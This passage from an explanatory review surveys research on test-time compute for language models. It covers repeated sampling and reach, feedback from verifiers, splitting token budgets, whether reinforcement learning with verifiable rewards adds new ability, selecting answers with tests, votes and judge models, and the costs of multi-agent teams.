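- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. The threshold of two is there to exclude lucky successes.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, counting only tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within its reach.

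For each test, they fitted a regression on release date and task difficulty. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Test | Reach (percentage points) | Reliability (percentage points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) | +25 | +15 | −33% |
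| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | +10 | No clear change | −49% |

Reach improved on every test, and reliability improved on all but one. On the security exercises, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, most of the gains in both came on the harder tasks. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems, which are public and may have been in the newer models' training data.

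The measure can't establish that a newer model's greater reach is beyond what an older model could achieve with more attempts. If a model makes ten attempts at a task, it will meet the threshold of two successes only about 9% of the time when its chance of success per attempt is 5%, but 99% of the time when that chance is 50%. A newer model can therefore "unlock" a task that the older model would also have solved occasionally, given a hundred attempts. McFadyen and colleagues did not give the older models that many.

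The models received far more tokens than usual, and the older ones often gained less from the increase. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. On the security exercises, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and the size of the gain, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. There was almost no such relation on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Where the relation holds, extra computation widens the gap between weak and strong models.

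The gain from extra tokens also varied widely by test. Averaged over the six models, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about the same on Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added about 0.3 points on HealthBench.

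### What a model gains from hearing that it is wrong

Models scored higher on all five main tests when they could submit more than one answer. The gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions raised the share of attempts containing a right answer by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. On the other three tests, McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically clear effect of feedback on eventual success.

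Feedback helped a great deal on the expert questions, and the way attempts ended suggests that it did so mainly by keeping the model searching after a wrong answer. To save computation, the researchers stopped an attempt when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 98% of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam ended this way. With feedback, half of the attempts reached a right answer, and these took slightly more submissions on average than successful attempts without feedback.

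This feedback comes from a perfect or nearly perfect verifier, which a user with a new expert question does not have. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic mainly where the work can be checked outside the model, such as by running the code or verifying a formal proof.

Even the scores without feedback depend on some help from a verifier, because a model gets credit if any of its submissions was right. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because a model that found a correct repair kept it.

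### One long attempt or ten short ones

An operator with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long attempt or divide them among several independent ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing the same attempts. They asked how often at least one of k attempts would succeed if the total budget were B tokens and each attempt had to stop after B/k. The averages over the six models, with the largest budget for each test, were as follows.

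| Test | One long attempt | Ten attempts, a tenth of the budget each | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

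On the first three tests, the model can run code and build on its earlier work. Dividing the budget cuts each attempt off early, so ten attempts do better only when a tenth of the budget is enough to finish the task. On the last two, the model just answers a question, so starting over loses little work and may help it escape a wrong idea.

The large gains on those two tests should be discounted somewhat, because the two arrangements have the same token limit but may not use the same number of tokens. A long attempt that ends because the model keeps repeating itself leaves much of its budget unused, while ten separate attempts can each use some.

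The two tests also rely on a judge model to mark the answers, so making ten attempts raises the chance that a wrong answer is marked correct. McFadyen and colleagues checked this by having two stronger models re-mark a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original judge had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, marking errors could add at most half a percentage point over ten attempts, so they don't explain the 19-point gain on that test.

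The HealthBench gain is less certain. Scores on that test are continuous, and the researchers counted a success when the best answer scored above the overall median, so a single attempt succeeds half the time. The judge scored about 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and about 18% at least 0.2 too low. Some of the 28-point gain probably comes from these errors. One high score out of ten is enough for a success, so an upward error can turn a failure into a success, and a downward error on another attempt does not undo it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which would be true of an average score but is not true of the best of ten. The errors clustered on particular questions, which reduces this effect.

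Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five tests. On FrontierMath, the three most recent of the six models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The pattern is tentative because there were only six models and 12 mathematics problems. Newer models may gain less because they solve more tasks on the first attempt, which leaves fewer for the other attempts to solve. They may also be better at noticing and abandoning a bad approach, so they no longer need an outside restart to escape it.

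### Turning coverage into single-attempt accuracy

Developers can also use repeated sampling during training. The model tries each problem several times, a verifier marks the answers, and training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has been central to the "reasoning" models that companies have released since 2024.

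One widely used version, called GRPO, works as follows. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.6 and each wrong answer's is −0.4. If half are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare in its group.

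If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Training can therefore convert coverage into accuracy only on problems the model can solve within a modest number of attempts.

When reinforcement learning works, the developer does the sampling and checking only once, on problems with known answers, and users get a better single attempt without having to select anything. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 34.5% to about 75% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems the model had not trained on.

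The verifier matters as much in training as it does in selecting among finished answers. If a model is right once in a thousand attempts and the test accepts 1% of wrong answers, about ten of every eleven rewarded answers are wrong, and training makes all eleven more likely. A bad test in best-of-N affects only the answer being selected, but a model trained on that test learns its mistakes and repeats them on questions where nobody is checking.

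### Whether training adds anything new

Yue and colleagues asked whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes its existing successes more frequent. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The untrained version is called the base model. (For programming and visual problems, the starting point was a model that had already learned to follow instructions.)

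The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Figures from one training run show the change over time, as percentages of problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

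| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on new problems and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps mainly improved accuracy on the training problems. On new problems, they raised accuracy by three points and lowered coverage by more than four.

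Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that its starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not.

The researchers think the cause is that training can only reinforce answers the model already samples. Answers unlike its usual ones are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so the training never teaches it a new method. Less varied output explains only part of the lost coverage. When they raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's, its coverage was still lower at large numbers of attempts.

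A model of the same size that had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, was well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. In this experiment, training on a better model's solutions widened coverage, which the model's own practice had not.

The loss of coverage is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH500 with 256 attempts, all six trained models scored 96.4% to 97.4%, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. On the new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. These differences are small enough to be noise, and the results fit the claim that training adds little coverage better than the claim that it always reduces it.

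### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that ordinary coverage overstates the base model's ability. Given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short answer, a base model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They propose a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct reasoning.

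The researchers applied this measure to a 32-billion-parameter base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning, using a judge model to assess the reasoning. The trained model scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also offer a proof that rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β, then in a large group of answers, those with sound reasoning earn more than the average reward and the others earn less. Suppose α = 0.9, β = 0.1, and 20% of the model's attempts reason soundly. The average reward is then 0.26. On average, sound attempts earn 0.64 more than this and unsound ones earn 0.16 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

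The proof answers the worry that training only rewards lucky guesses, but it does not refute Yue and colleagues' main claim. It shows that the model will reason soundly more often on problems where it sometimes does so already, but not that sound reasoning will appear on problems where the model had none. The result also depends on the verifier. If a lax test passes shortcuts more often than sound reasoning, β exceeds α, and by the same algebra training makes sound reasoning rarer.

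Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read some of the reasoning themselves. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME24 problems, the figures were five of six for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and four of six for the trained one. Wen and colleagues propose the same standard, and the base model met it about as often as the trained model. But the sample was tiny and the models were smaller.

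Wen and colleagues used a model to read the answers, so they could check far more of them. They confirmed its reliability with manual checks, but even a low error rate matters with a thousand attempts per problem. Accepting faulty reasoning would inflate the score of whichever model guesses more, while marking down valid but untidy work would lower the score of the base model, whose output is often badly formatted.

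Programming problems are a better check on whether base models catch up by guessing, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. If guessing were the whole explanation, base models should not catch up on these problems, but Yue and colleagues found that they did on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. Wen and colleagues cite an opposite result by Chen and colleagues, whose trained model kept its lead on a later version of the benchmark, with gains in coverage reported at up to 1,024 attempts. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who saw new patterns of reasoning emerge after training but still measured a loss of coverage. Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had trained on too narrow a range of problems and stopped too soon. The dispute is unresolved even for small models, and because most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters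 or fewer, applying their results to the largest models requires extrapolation.

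## Experiments on picking the right answer from many

Even the strongest current models solve more tasks with several attempts than with one. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra gains 13 percentage points from five attempts instead of one, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gains 21, according to leaderboard figures that Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) cite in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. These are gains in coverage, so an operator still has to pick out the successful attempt to return better answers. Researchers have tried to do this with tests, votes, reward models and judge models.

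### Programs that pass a short test suite

A test that accepts some wrong answers limits accuracy, no matter how many attempts a model makes. Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises that each come with a few tests. They accepted programs using only these original tests, as a user with no others would, and then checked whether the accepted programs were right using the many more tests that other researchers had since written for the same exercises.

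The researchers collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise from each model (1,000 from one weak model) and 50 per MBPP exercise. For each exercise, they calculated what share of the programs that passed the short tests also passed the fuller ones. Averaged over all exercises, this share is the accuracy an operator would reach by resampling without limit until a program passed the short tests.

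Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relation was nearly linear across several model families. Some of the weaker models stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile programs that happen to satisfy the tests. That may be true, but the formula for resampling until a test passes predicts the same pattern even if it isn't. Suppose the short tests pass 25% of wrong programs, whichever model wrote them. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on an exercise, 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a weak model is right 30% of the time, only 63% of its accepted programs are right. The weak model's mistakes are no harder to catch, but it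 makes more of them, so more get through. To show that weaker models' mistakes are harder to catch, a study would have to compare the share of each model's wrong programs that pass.

The researchers also read some of the wrong programs that had passed the short tests. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program selected the right numbers but rounded each one down to an integer, and the short tests missed this because they contained only integers. Another program sorted a list of number words but dropped the repeated ones. A third was too slow on large inputs. Some failures were debatable. One exercise doesn't specify how to handle an empty list, and a program that reported an error failed the fuller tests, which required an empty list.

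Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. More than 10% of accepted programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP exercises in the analysis. The limit therefore depends on these test suites as well as on the models.

People wrote the short tests in this experiment. A user without tests for new code could ask a model to write some, but these might reject correct programs or reflect the model's misreading of the task. Stroebl and colleagues left the study of model-written tests for later work.

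When the researchers asked for a particular naming style, a comment on every line or a maximum line length, the wrong programs that passed also followed the instructions less often than the right ones did.

### When a wrong answer does harm

Most studies of repeated sampling score a wrong answer the same as no answer, but a program with a hidden bug may be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a right program a reward of 1, an accepted wrong program a penalty of c, and no accepted program a score of 0. They deducted nothing for computation. To see how the reward changed with the number of attempts, they replayed each model's 200 programs per exercise in 1,000 random orders.

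With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models shown. A high enough penalty made it best not to try at all, as in the paper's mathematical model.

If an accepted program is right with probability q, and the penalty for accepting a wrong one is c, accepting it is worth q − (1 − q)c on average. This is positive only if q is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 89% for a penalty of 8. Programs that pass after many failures come mostly from hard exercises, so q falls as failures accumulate, and from some point on, accepting another program loses more than it gains on average.

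The best number of attempts varied a lot between models when the penalty was low. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models, it rose slowly, which made many more attempts worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. An operator therefore cannot assume that five attempts is a safe limit for a new model. They would have to measure the limit, using a better test than the one in use.

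### Votes and reward models

Majority voting takes the least compute of the methods for choosing among answers that can't be checked by running them. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, in which accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls increased, because the questions were a mixture of easy and hard ones.

Suppose half the questions in a yes-or-no set are easy, and a model answers each of those correctly 80% of the time and each of the others correctly 45% of the time.

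| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 11 | 99% | 37% | 68% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 1,001 | Nearly 100% | Under 0.1% | 50% |

Nearly all the benefit of voting on the easy questions comes within the first dozen votes. The damage on the hard questions comes later, because a 45% chance of being right is close to even and it takes many votes before the wrong side wins reliably. Voting would therefore look better than a single attempt at 11 votes but worse at 101, so an experimenter's conclusion would depend on where they stopped.

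Voting still compares well with more expensive methods when there are only a few answers. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three answers to each of 60 competition mathematics problems, then applied different selectors to the same sets of answers. A majority vote returned the correct answer in 182 of 292 sets, and a judge model that read all three answers did so in 186. Leaving out the judge reduced the total cost by 12% to 21%, depending on the model.

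Some methods merge answers instead of counting them. In one that Buvanesh and colleagues tested, the model reads a few of its earlier answers, writes an improved one, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. When they raised the number of answers per round from 8 to 128, final accuracy on programming problems fell by six percentage points, although computation rose about sixteenfold. On one problem they examined in detail, the model tried to call an unavailable testing tool instead of handing in a program in 5.8% of its first answers. It copied this behaviour in later rounds, and by the last round 40% of answers contained it. When the researchers had the model score all the answers after each round and discard the worse half, the behaviour almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

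Reward models learn to imitate people's ratings from a limited number of examples, so they overrate some answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answer among thousands tends to select one of those. Gao and colleagues (2022), cited by Stroebl and colleagues, analysed how strong selection by an imperfect reward model can make true quality worse. With a flawed pass-or-fail test, accuracy on a given problem only levels off, because the test doesn't favour one accepted answer over another. Yano and colleagues' account of extreme scores among wrong answers explains when accuracy should decline. More recent experiments with judge models have mostly found that accuracy levels off, but they have chosen among 128 answers at most.

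### A judge model against a few examples

Yang and colleagues also compared selectors on 100 programming problems. Each problem came with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, and a program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. Each of the five models wrote three programs per problem, which gave 500 cases with three programs to choose from in each.

| Method | Correct submissions out of 500 |
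|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Judge model picks one of three programs | 376 |
| The same, but the first program stands if the judge returns nothing usable | 437 |
| Submit the program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

Using the judge appeared to give worse results than a single attempt, but most of the loss came from the many cases where the judge returned no usable choice and the experiment counted an empty submission as wrong. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 of the 77 submissions by which the judge trailed selection by public examples. The other 16 reflect worse choices by the judge, even though it could also use the examples. Selecting by examples also cost 12% to 49% less.

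The same study included a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each problem once. On the mathematics problems, the best of the inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved from 76.7% with one attempt to 86.7% with three answers and a judge, at a cost of 17.6 cents per problem. Opus scored 95.0% and cost less, at 10.3 cents per problem. On the programming problems, Flash already outscored Opus with a single attempt, 99% to 93%.

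### Comparing, ranking and revising

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, built a more elaborate selector that uses no tests at all. One model writes the answers, judges them and revises them. For a programming problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes 20 programs independently.
2. It compares each program with four others chosen at random. For each pair, it says which program is more likely to pass the hidden tests and writes one sentence about each program's main strength or flaw.
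3. A statistical method turns the 40 results into a ranking.
4. The top five programs stay in the pool unchanged. The model also rewrites each of the top 15, using the comments from the comparisons, and it may start afresh if the approach is wrong. The bottom five drop out, so the pool again has 20 programs.
5. After three rounds of steps 2 to 4, the model compares each program with ten others, and the procedure returns the program with the highest rank.

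The ranking method, called Bradley–Terry after two statisticians, gives every program a score. If two programs have scores a and b, the model assumes that the first will win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer finds the scores for the programs that best fit all the observed results. A program whose score is one point higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. These scores are better than win counts because each program meets only four opponents, and a win against a strong program is worth more than a win against a weak one.

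The whole procedure takes about 285 calls to the model, but many can run at the same time, so the researchers estimate it could finish in 27 minutes. They tested it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 192 competition problems. They classed 64 of these as hard, and on those at most 35% of the first 20 programs were right.

| | All 192 problems | 64 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61% | 11% |
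| Highest-ranked of the first 20 programs | 72% | 23% |
| Highest-ranked program after three rounds of revision | 83% | 50% |
| At least one of the first 20 programs is right | 83% | 50% |

The rise from 61% to 83% came from both selection and revision. When the model only ranked its first 20 programs, it gained 11 percentage points, half of what a perfect verifier would have gained from the same programs. On the hard problems, it gained 12 points out of a possible 39. Most of the improvement on those problems came after revision, which raised the share of correct programs in the pool from 11% to 36%.

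The criticism from the comparisons explains only part of the benefit of revision. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues had the model rewrite 306 wrong programs and 194 right ones once each. Without comments, it repaired 48 wrong programs and broke 4 right ones. With comments from four comparisons, it repaired 74 and broke 6. Rewriting without comments therefore produced about two-thirds of the net gain achieved with them. The comments helped much more on problems of medium difficulty than on hard ones.

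### Are comparisons better than single scores?

Zhou and colleagues tested the judge on 500 pairs of programs, each with one right and one wrong program. They report that it was right 86% of the time when it compared the two programs, but only 59% of the time when it assessed them one by one. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the comparison required the judge only to name the better program, while the separate assessments required it to accept the right program and also reject the wrong one. A judge that tossed a coin would score 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

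The paper's data give a fairer figure. When the judge assessed programs separately, it accepted 96.4% of the right ones but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones, so both programs in a pair received the same verdict about 40% of the time. If a coin toss settled those cases, separate assessment would pick the right program in about 79% of pairs. Comparing the two programs is still better, but by about 7 percentage points instead of 27.

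The advantage in actual selection is also smaller than in the headline result. On the hard problems, 40 comparisons among the first 20 programs led to a right choice 23% of the time. Scoring the same programs separately, with 14 verdicts on each, did so 26% of the time. That took seven times as many judgements, so comparison was more efficient but not more accurate. When the researchers let the rival method revise its programs too, it reached 41%, against 50% for the full procedure, a difference of about six problems.

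### Weaker models with the same procedure

The full procedure also raised one weaker model to a stronger model's single-attempt score, but a second weaker model fell well short. Gemini 3 Flash solved 39% of the 75 medium problems with one attempt and 76% with the full procedure, which equals Gemini 3.1 Pro's single-attempt score. With the full procedure, 3.1 Pro reached 99% on the same problems. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 28% to 60% on the 53 easy problems, where 3.1 Pro scores almost 100% with one attempt. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because the researchers defined "easy" by what 3.1 Pro nearly always solves.

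On 17 of the problems that the two weaker models attempted, none of the first 20 programs was right. In every later round, at most one program in 20 solved any of them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method probably strengthens partial ability rather than creating new ability, though they did not test this directly. Their conclusion fits the small effect of comments on hard problems, since a judge that cannot solve a problem can offer little useful criticism.

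### Where the ranking made things worse

Zhou and colleagues also tried a shorter version, with 12 answers and two rounds of revision, on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the accuracy of the highest-ranked answer and omits two fields with one question each.

| Field | Questions | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34 | 56% | 61% |
| Biology and medicine | 7 | 43% | 57% |
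| Physics | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Computer science and AI | 15 | 67% | 64% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Other | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| All | 82 | 58.5% | 54.3% |

They interpret this as a gain in fields with objectively checkable answers and a loss in subjective ones, where the judge's comparisons are less reliable. The differences are too small to establish this, with a gain of one question in physics and losses of two in the humanities and three in the "other" category. "Subjective" is also imprecise, because every question on this exam has an answer in its key. The judge may simply have known less about those subjects.

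There is firmer evidence that the ranking was at fault. Over the same two rounds of revision, majority-vote accuracy rose by 3.1 points and the average accuracy of the answers did not fall, but the judge picked worse answers from among them.

### What more judging can and cannot correct

If a judge model is unreliable, an operator can ask it for more verdicts and average them. Buvanesh and colleagues studied how far this helps. They looked at pairs of answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and asked how often the scoring method would rank the wrong answer at least as high as the right one. They call this probability p and split it into two parts:

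p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, which is large when the judge makes the same mistake every time. The second is the variance, which is large when the judge's ranking changes between occasions. If p = 0.5, each part is 0.25. If p = 1, the judge always prefers the wrong answer, so the variance is zero and the whole error is bias.

Averaging moves p towards 0 or 1. Suppose a judge's scores vary, but the right answer gets 7 out of 10 on average and the wrong one gets 6. A single pair of scores may put them in the wrong order, but the averages of 50 scores rarely will. If the wrong answer gets 8 on average, averaging 50 scores makes the mistake nearly certain. The same problem appears in Iyengar's result on repeated verdicts, where deceptive wrong answers gain the most from a majority.

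The researchers tested this with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, programming and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and then scored them itself in random groups of four, with new groups in every round. Each answer's final score was its average over all rounds. Going from 10 to 20 rounds reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. By extrapolating the trend in variance, the researchers estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error with unlimited rounds of scoring.

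Accuracy therefore stopped rising an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage. The pattern was similar for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made eight attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. Its accuracy in choosing among them levelled off about nine points below coverage.

One mathematics problem shows how bias arises and how comparison can reduce it. The problem gives three equations for the positive numbers x, y and z, and asks for the smallest possible value of their product, which is 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B often assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, which leads to 576. Of its 128 solutions, 67 gave 576 and 45 gave 1/576, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer.

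The model gave one of these wrong solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when scoring it alone, but 1 or 2 out of 10 in 17 of 20 trials when scoring it in groups of four. In one such group, another solution had the answer 1/576. The model noted that this was smaller, checked whether it satisfied the equations and found the false assumption.

This remedy works best when right answers are fairly common. In the example, a random group had about a 73% chance of including a right solution along with the wrong one. If only one of the 128 solutions had been right, the chance would have been about 2%. Comparison may therefore help least on the problems that need the most attempts, because few groups will include a right answer that could expose the usual mistake.

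Another way to reduce bias is to use a different judge. When GPT-OSS-20B scored Qwen3.5-4B's answers instead of Qwen scoring its own, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. This is a large gain from the same set of answers, but it comes from using a more capable model to select among them. Whether giving the problems directly to that model would have cost less is a separate question.

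A different judge can be useful without being more capable. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much bias as Qwen on the programming problems, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Qwen alone was right on 6.2% of all pairs, and Gemma alone on 7.7%. A panel of different models could in principle correct some of these errors, but not the errors that its members share.

### Best-of-N on open-ended questions

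Some questions have no single right answer, so a judge's choice can't simply be marked right or wrong. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied selection among answers to 200 medical and 200 scientific questions that call for a written explanation. Each question came with a rubric that listed the points a good answer should make and the mistakes it should avoid, weighted by importance.

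Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote up to 40 answers per question. A larger model (GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B) read each answer with the rubric and scored it from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the highest-scoring answer on each point of the rubric separately.

The selected answer scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were four to choose from, and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. Selection helped in all 32 combinations of writer, judge, subject and number of answers. The average quality of the answers stayed about the same, so the improvement came from choosing among them.

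The gain grew about as much as the simple theory of best-of-N predicts. For a normal distribution, the best of 40 draws is on average 2.1 times as far above the mean as the best of four, and the measured gain from 40 answers was 2.2 times the gain from four. This suggests that the judge's scores matched the grader's about as well among the top answers as among the rest. Up to 40 answers, there was no sign that choosing from more had begun to favour ones that the judge overrated.

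But that conclusion depends on the grader. The judge and the grader used the same rubric, so the experiment shows that one model can find answers that another model will also rate highly by the same criteria. If both models rate a persuasive but false statement as correct, the measured gain would keep rising while the true quality stayed the same or fell. This risk is greatest when the two models have similar training, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B belong to the same family.

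The rubric also gives the judge information that a user with a new question would not have. A list of the points a good medical answer should contain is close to an answer key, so the result is most relevant when someone can list in advance what a good answer needs. A hospital might do this for common enquiries, but a scientist looking for a new hypothesis could not.

This also affects another result that seems to favour numbers over quality. Zhang and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter judge, given the rubric, to score unfinished answers at each stage, and the small model continued only the most promising ones. With the largest search, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 52.3 on the medical questions, level with the 52.2 that Llama-3.1-8B, which has about five times as many parameters, scored without any search. On the scientific questions, the small model reached 48.9, below Llama's 55.1. When Llama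 used the same search on those questions, its own score fell in every case, to as low as 40.5, which suggests that unfinished answers are hard to judge.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives direct evidence about what a grader like this one can miss. It tested judge models on the work of research agents, systems that search for sources and write long reports. The researchers took existing reports and records of the agents' work and used a language model to insert one specific error into each, such as a claim that the evidence does not support. Two annotators confirmed each error. A judge model then scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

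On 200 pairs of reports, the best of 14 judge models, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded 47.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, the grader in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, succeeded 46.5%. The researchers counted equal scores as failures, and a judge that overlooks a small change will often give both versions the same score, so these results are not worse than guessing. But in more than half of the pairs, the error did not lower the judge's score.

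The grader in the best-of-N experiment was probably more reliable than 46.5% suggests, because two independently written answers differ more than an answer and a copy with one altered passage, and because the grader had a rubric for each question. Human verdicts on the same answers would be needed to know how much of the 17.2-point gain an expert reader would also see, but Zhang and colleagues used models even to produce the reference labels for measuring their judges' accuracy.

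## Controlled experiments on cooperating agents

Cooperating agents can divide a task, share what they find and catch mistakes before giving a final answer. Agents working independently do none of this, and they may all spend most of their effort on the same easy early steps.

Cooperation also has drawbacks. Agents use tokens to write and read messages. A single agent has all its earlier work in its context, but a team member has only what the others report, and a summary can leave out an important detail. The number of possible channels also grows quickly, since n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for a team of eight and 496 for a team of 32. Once agents read each other's answers, their errors are no longer independent, so a persuasive mistake can spread through the team.

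### Teams against a single agent

To find out whether a team is worth its costs, an experimenter has to give a single agent the same tools, instructions and computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to do this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

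- In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator hands out subtasks, reviews the results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also exchange messages directly.

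The preprint covered 180 configurations, each a combination of model, team structure and benchmark. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), added two benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models. The figures for independent teams on the first three benchmarks come from rounded percentage changes.

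| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
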